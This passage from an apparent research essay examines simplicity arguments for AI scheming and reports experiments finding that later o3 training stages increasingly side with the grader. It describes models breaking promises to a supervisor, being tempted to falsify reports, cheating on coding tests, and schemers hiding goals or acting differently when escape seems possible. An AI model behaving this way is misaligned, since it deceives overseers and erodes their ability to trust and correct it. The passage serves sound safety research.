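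This result holds in any language in which the addition program is much shorter than 992 digits, because the training examples eliminate almost all the bad programs. It therefore doesn't depend on simplicity realism.

Training examples can't separate a schemer from an aligned model if both always earn the same reward. Their relative probability depends entirely on the prior, as it does for green and grue. By Carlsmith's estimate, the simplest schemer might save at most 50 bits, and a change of language could easily reverse a gap of that size. Weighting by length therefore answers the parody, but using it to compare schemers with aligned models still requires simplicity realism or some other reason to prefer one language.

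Belrose and Pope warn that "simple" can end up as just another word for "likely", which is Carlsmith's point about trivial simplicity.

They also parody the simplicity argument by arguing that SGD should prefer an overfitting network, since it could do something very simple outside the training set, such as giving the same answer every time. Carlsmith answers that it doesn't seem simple to fit the training data and then switch to a different function. The calculation above supports him, because the network would need some way to tell the 992 training problems from the rest. A schemer doesn't need to recognize its training examples, because it pursues one goal throughout and behaves differently when it sees a chance to succeed.

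Belrose and Pope think SGD's known biases are evidence against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, but a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. They add that deep networks work like collections of shallower ones, which would be poor at the chains of reasoning that scheming requires. This second point applies less to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, since they can work through a long chain one step at a time. Carlsmith thinks evidence about SGD's biases would be more useful than further debate about indifference, and says he would give less attention to counting arguments if there were good evidence of this kind.

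### Reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3

Experiments on trained models have so far concentrated on reward-seeking. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that tries to do what they intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader:

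1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and another party prefers the opposite.
2. They trained a copy of the model on these documents.
3. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences exchanged.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured whose preference each one followed.

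The other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional European law. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents described what each party preferred but not how AI models behaved, so that the models would have no behaviour to copy. The conflict between the parties matters because a model that learned only that the grader likes double quotation marks might infer that users like them too, and use them to please the users.

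To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers blame weak training of that version, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

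They then tested four stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies from each stage and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later stages sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. This increase was clear on short programming problems, but smaller and less certain on some other tasks. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the results changed little between stages.

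Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

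The late model's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. A similar pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports.

They also tested models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one style of code, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

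Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations for the increase, including whether later stages of o3 are better at absorbing the documents, and found that none adequately accounted for it. They can't rule out that something else in the documents made one party more persuasive.

The increase may not be a general effect of this kind of training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the blogger vigji applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such increase.

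### How a strategy can spread without being simple

The o3 results don't measure the length of any goal or the number of parameters it takes up. Højmark and colleagues explain the trend differently, saying that trying to work out what the grader will reward earns a high score in many environments.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose training lasts 20 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of every strategy that earns reward in the current environment. Each environment has a trick that works only there, while the general strategy "find out what the grader wants" works everywhere. At the start, each trick has 1,000 times the weight of the general strategy.

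If all 20 rounds take place in one environment, both weights double 20 times and the trick keeps its lead. If we divide the rounds evenly across ten environments, each trick's weight doubles only twice, while the general strategy's still doubles 20 times, leaving it with about 262 times the weight of each trick. This calculation doesn't use the strategies' lengths, but it does assume that what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

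*Physics of RL* describes a more careful toy model with the same behaviour, in which sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts with a very low probability. Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a general theory of such effects in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and they tested it on several training set-ups. They consider it crucial to identify the pressures that spread misaligned traits so that developers can address the root cause.

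Simplicity could still affect the starting weights. In the invented example, a general strategy that started ten bits further behind would need ten more rounds in other environments to catch up. So a small advantage in simplicity might matter little after long and varied training if the competing strategies differ in how widely they work.

But a schemer's strategy also works in every environment, because the schemer tries to score well in all of them. Varied training environments alone would therefore favour schemers and reward-seekers equally over models whose tricks work only in some of them. An aligned model also does well everywhere if the grader always rewards what the developers intend. If the grader makes mistakes, the aligned model misses reward that the other two can collect, and this disadvantage does not depend on the length of its goal's description.

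The o3 experiment can't separate schemers from reward-seekers either. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Since both kinds of model would earn the same reward, simplicity could affect which kind training produces, but so could the extra reasoning that a schemer needs.

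A newer version of the simplicity argument concerns motives like reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motives that do as well as possible in training. It adds that such motives are far from certain to arise, because some training techniques can help aligned models do nearly as well. This version depends less on simplicity than Hubinger's, because these motives can also earn more reward than an aligned one. But anyone who says that SGD favours them for their simplicity still has to say how to measure simplicity.

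The results also bear on whether models have a goal slot. If a single goal controlled everything o3 did, we might expect its preference for the grader to grow by a similar amount on every kind of task. The uneven increase fits Belrose and Pope's picture of separate habits somewhat better. However, the models may have failed to recall the documents on some tasks, which would also make the increase uneven.

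### What a direct test would look like

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how many parameters, or how many bits of code, a trained model needs to represent each of several competing goals. Such a test would need to measure this for each goal before finding out which one SGD selects, or the result could be true by definition.

Researchers could start with a model that already understands all the relevant concepts, then train it to pursue different goals using adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a model while its original parameters stay fixed. The size of the smallest adapter that makes the model pursue a goal well would give an estimate of how much complexity that goal adds. The argument depends on this added complexity of turning a known concept into a goal, not on the complexity of learning the concept.

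Researchers could then train fresh copies of the model in an environment where two goals earn exactly the same reward, and test each copy in a situation where the goals lead to different actions. Suppose goal A takes ten fewer bits to specify than goal B. If probability halves with each extra bit, only about one copy in 1,000 should learn B. If 450 in 1,000 did, SGD's preference for simpler goals would be far weaker than the halving rule predicts. In practice, estimates of the number of bits might not be accurate to within ten, so goals that differ by hundreds of bits would make a better test. Under the halving rule, every copy should then learn the simpler goal.

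Training might also favor a simple goal because its concept came up more often in earlier training, or because the model can pursue it with less computation. To separate these explanations, researchers could choose pairs of goals that are equally familiar and take the same amount of computation to pursue. They could also keep the two goals the same and vary the number of environments, to measure how much variety affects the result.

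The smallest adapter might depend on the adapter's design, just as the shortest program depends on the language. Researchers could repeat the measurements with several designs and check whether the goals rank in the same order each time. Schemers would be harder to include in the test, because a scheming model would have a reason to hide its goal from researchers.
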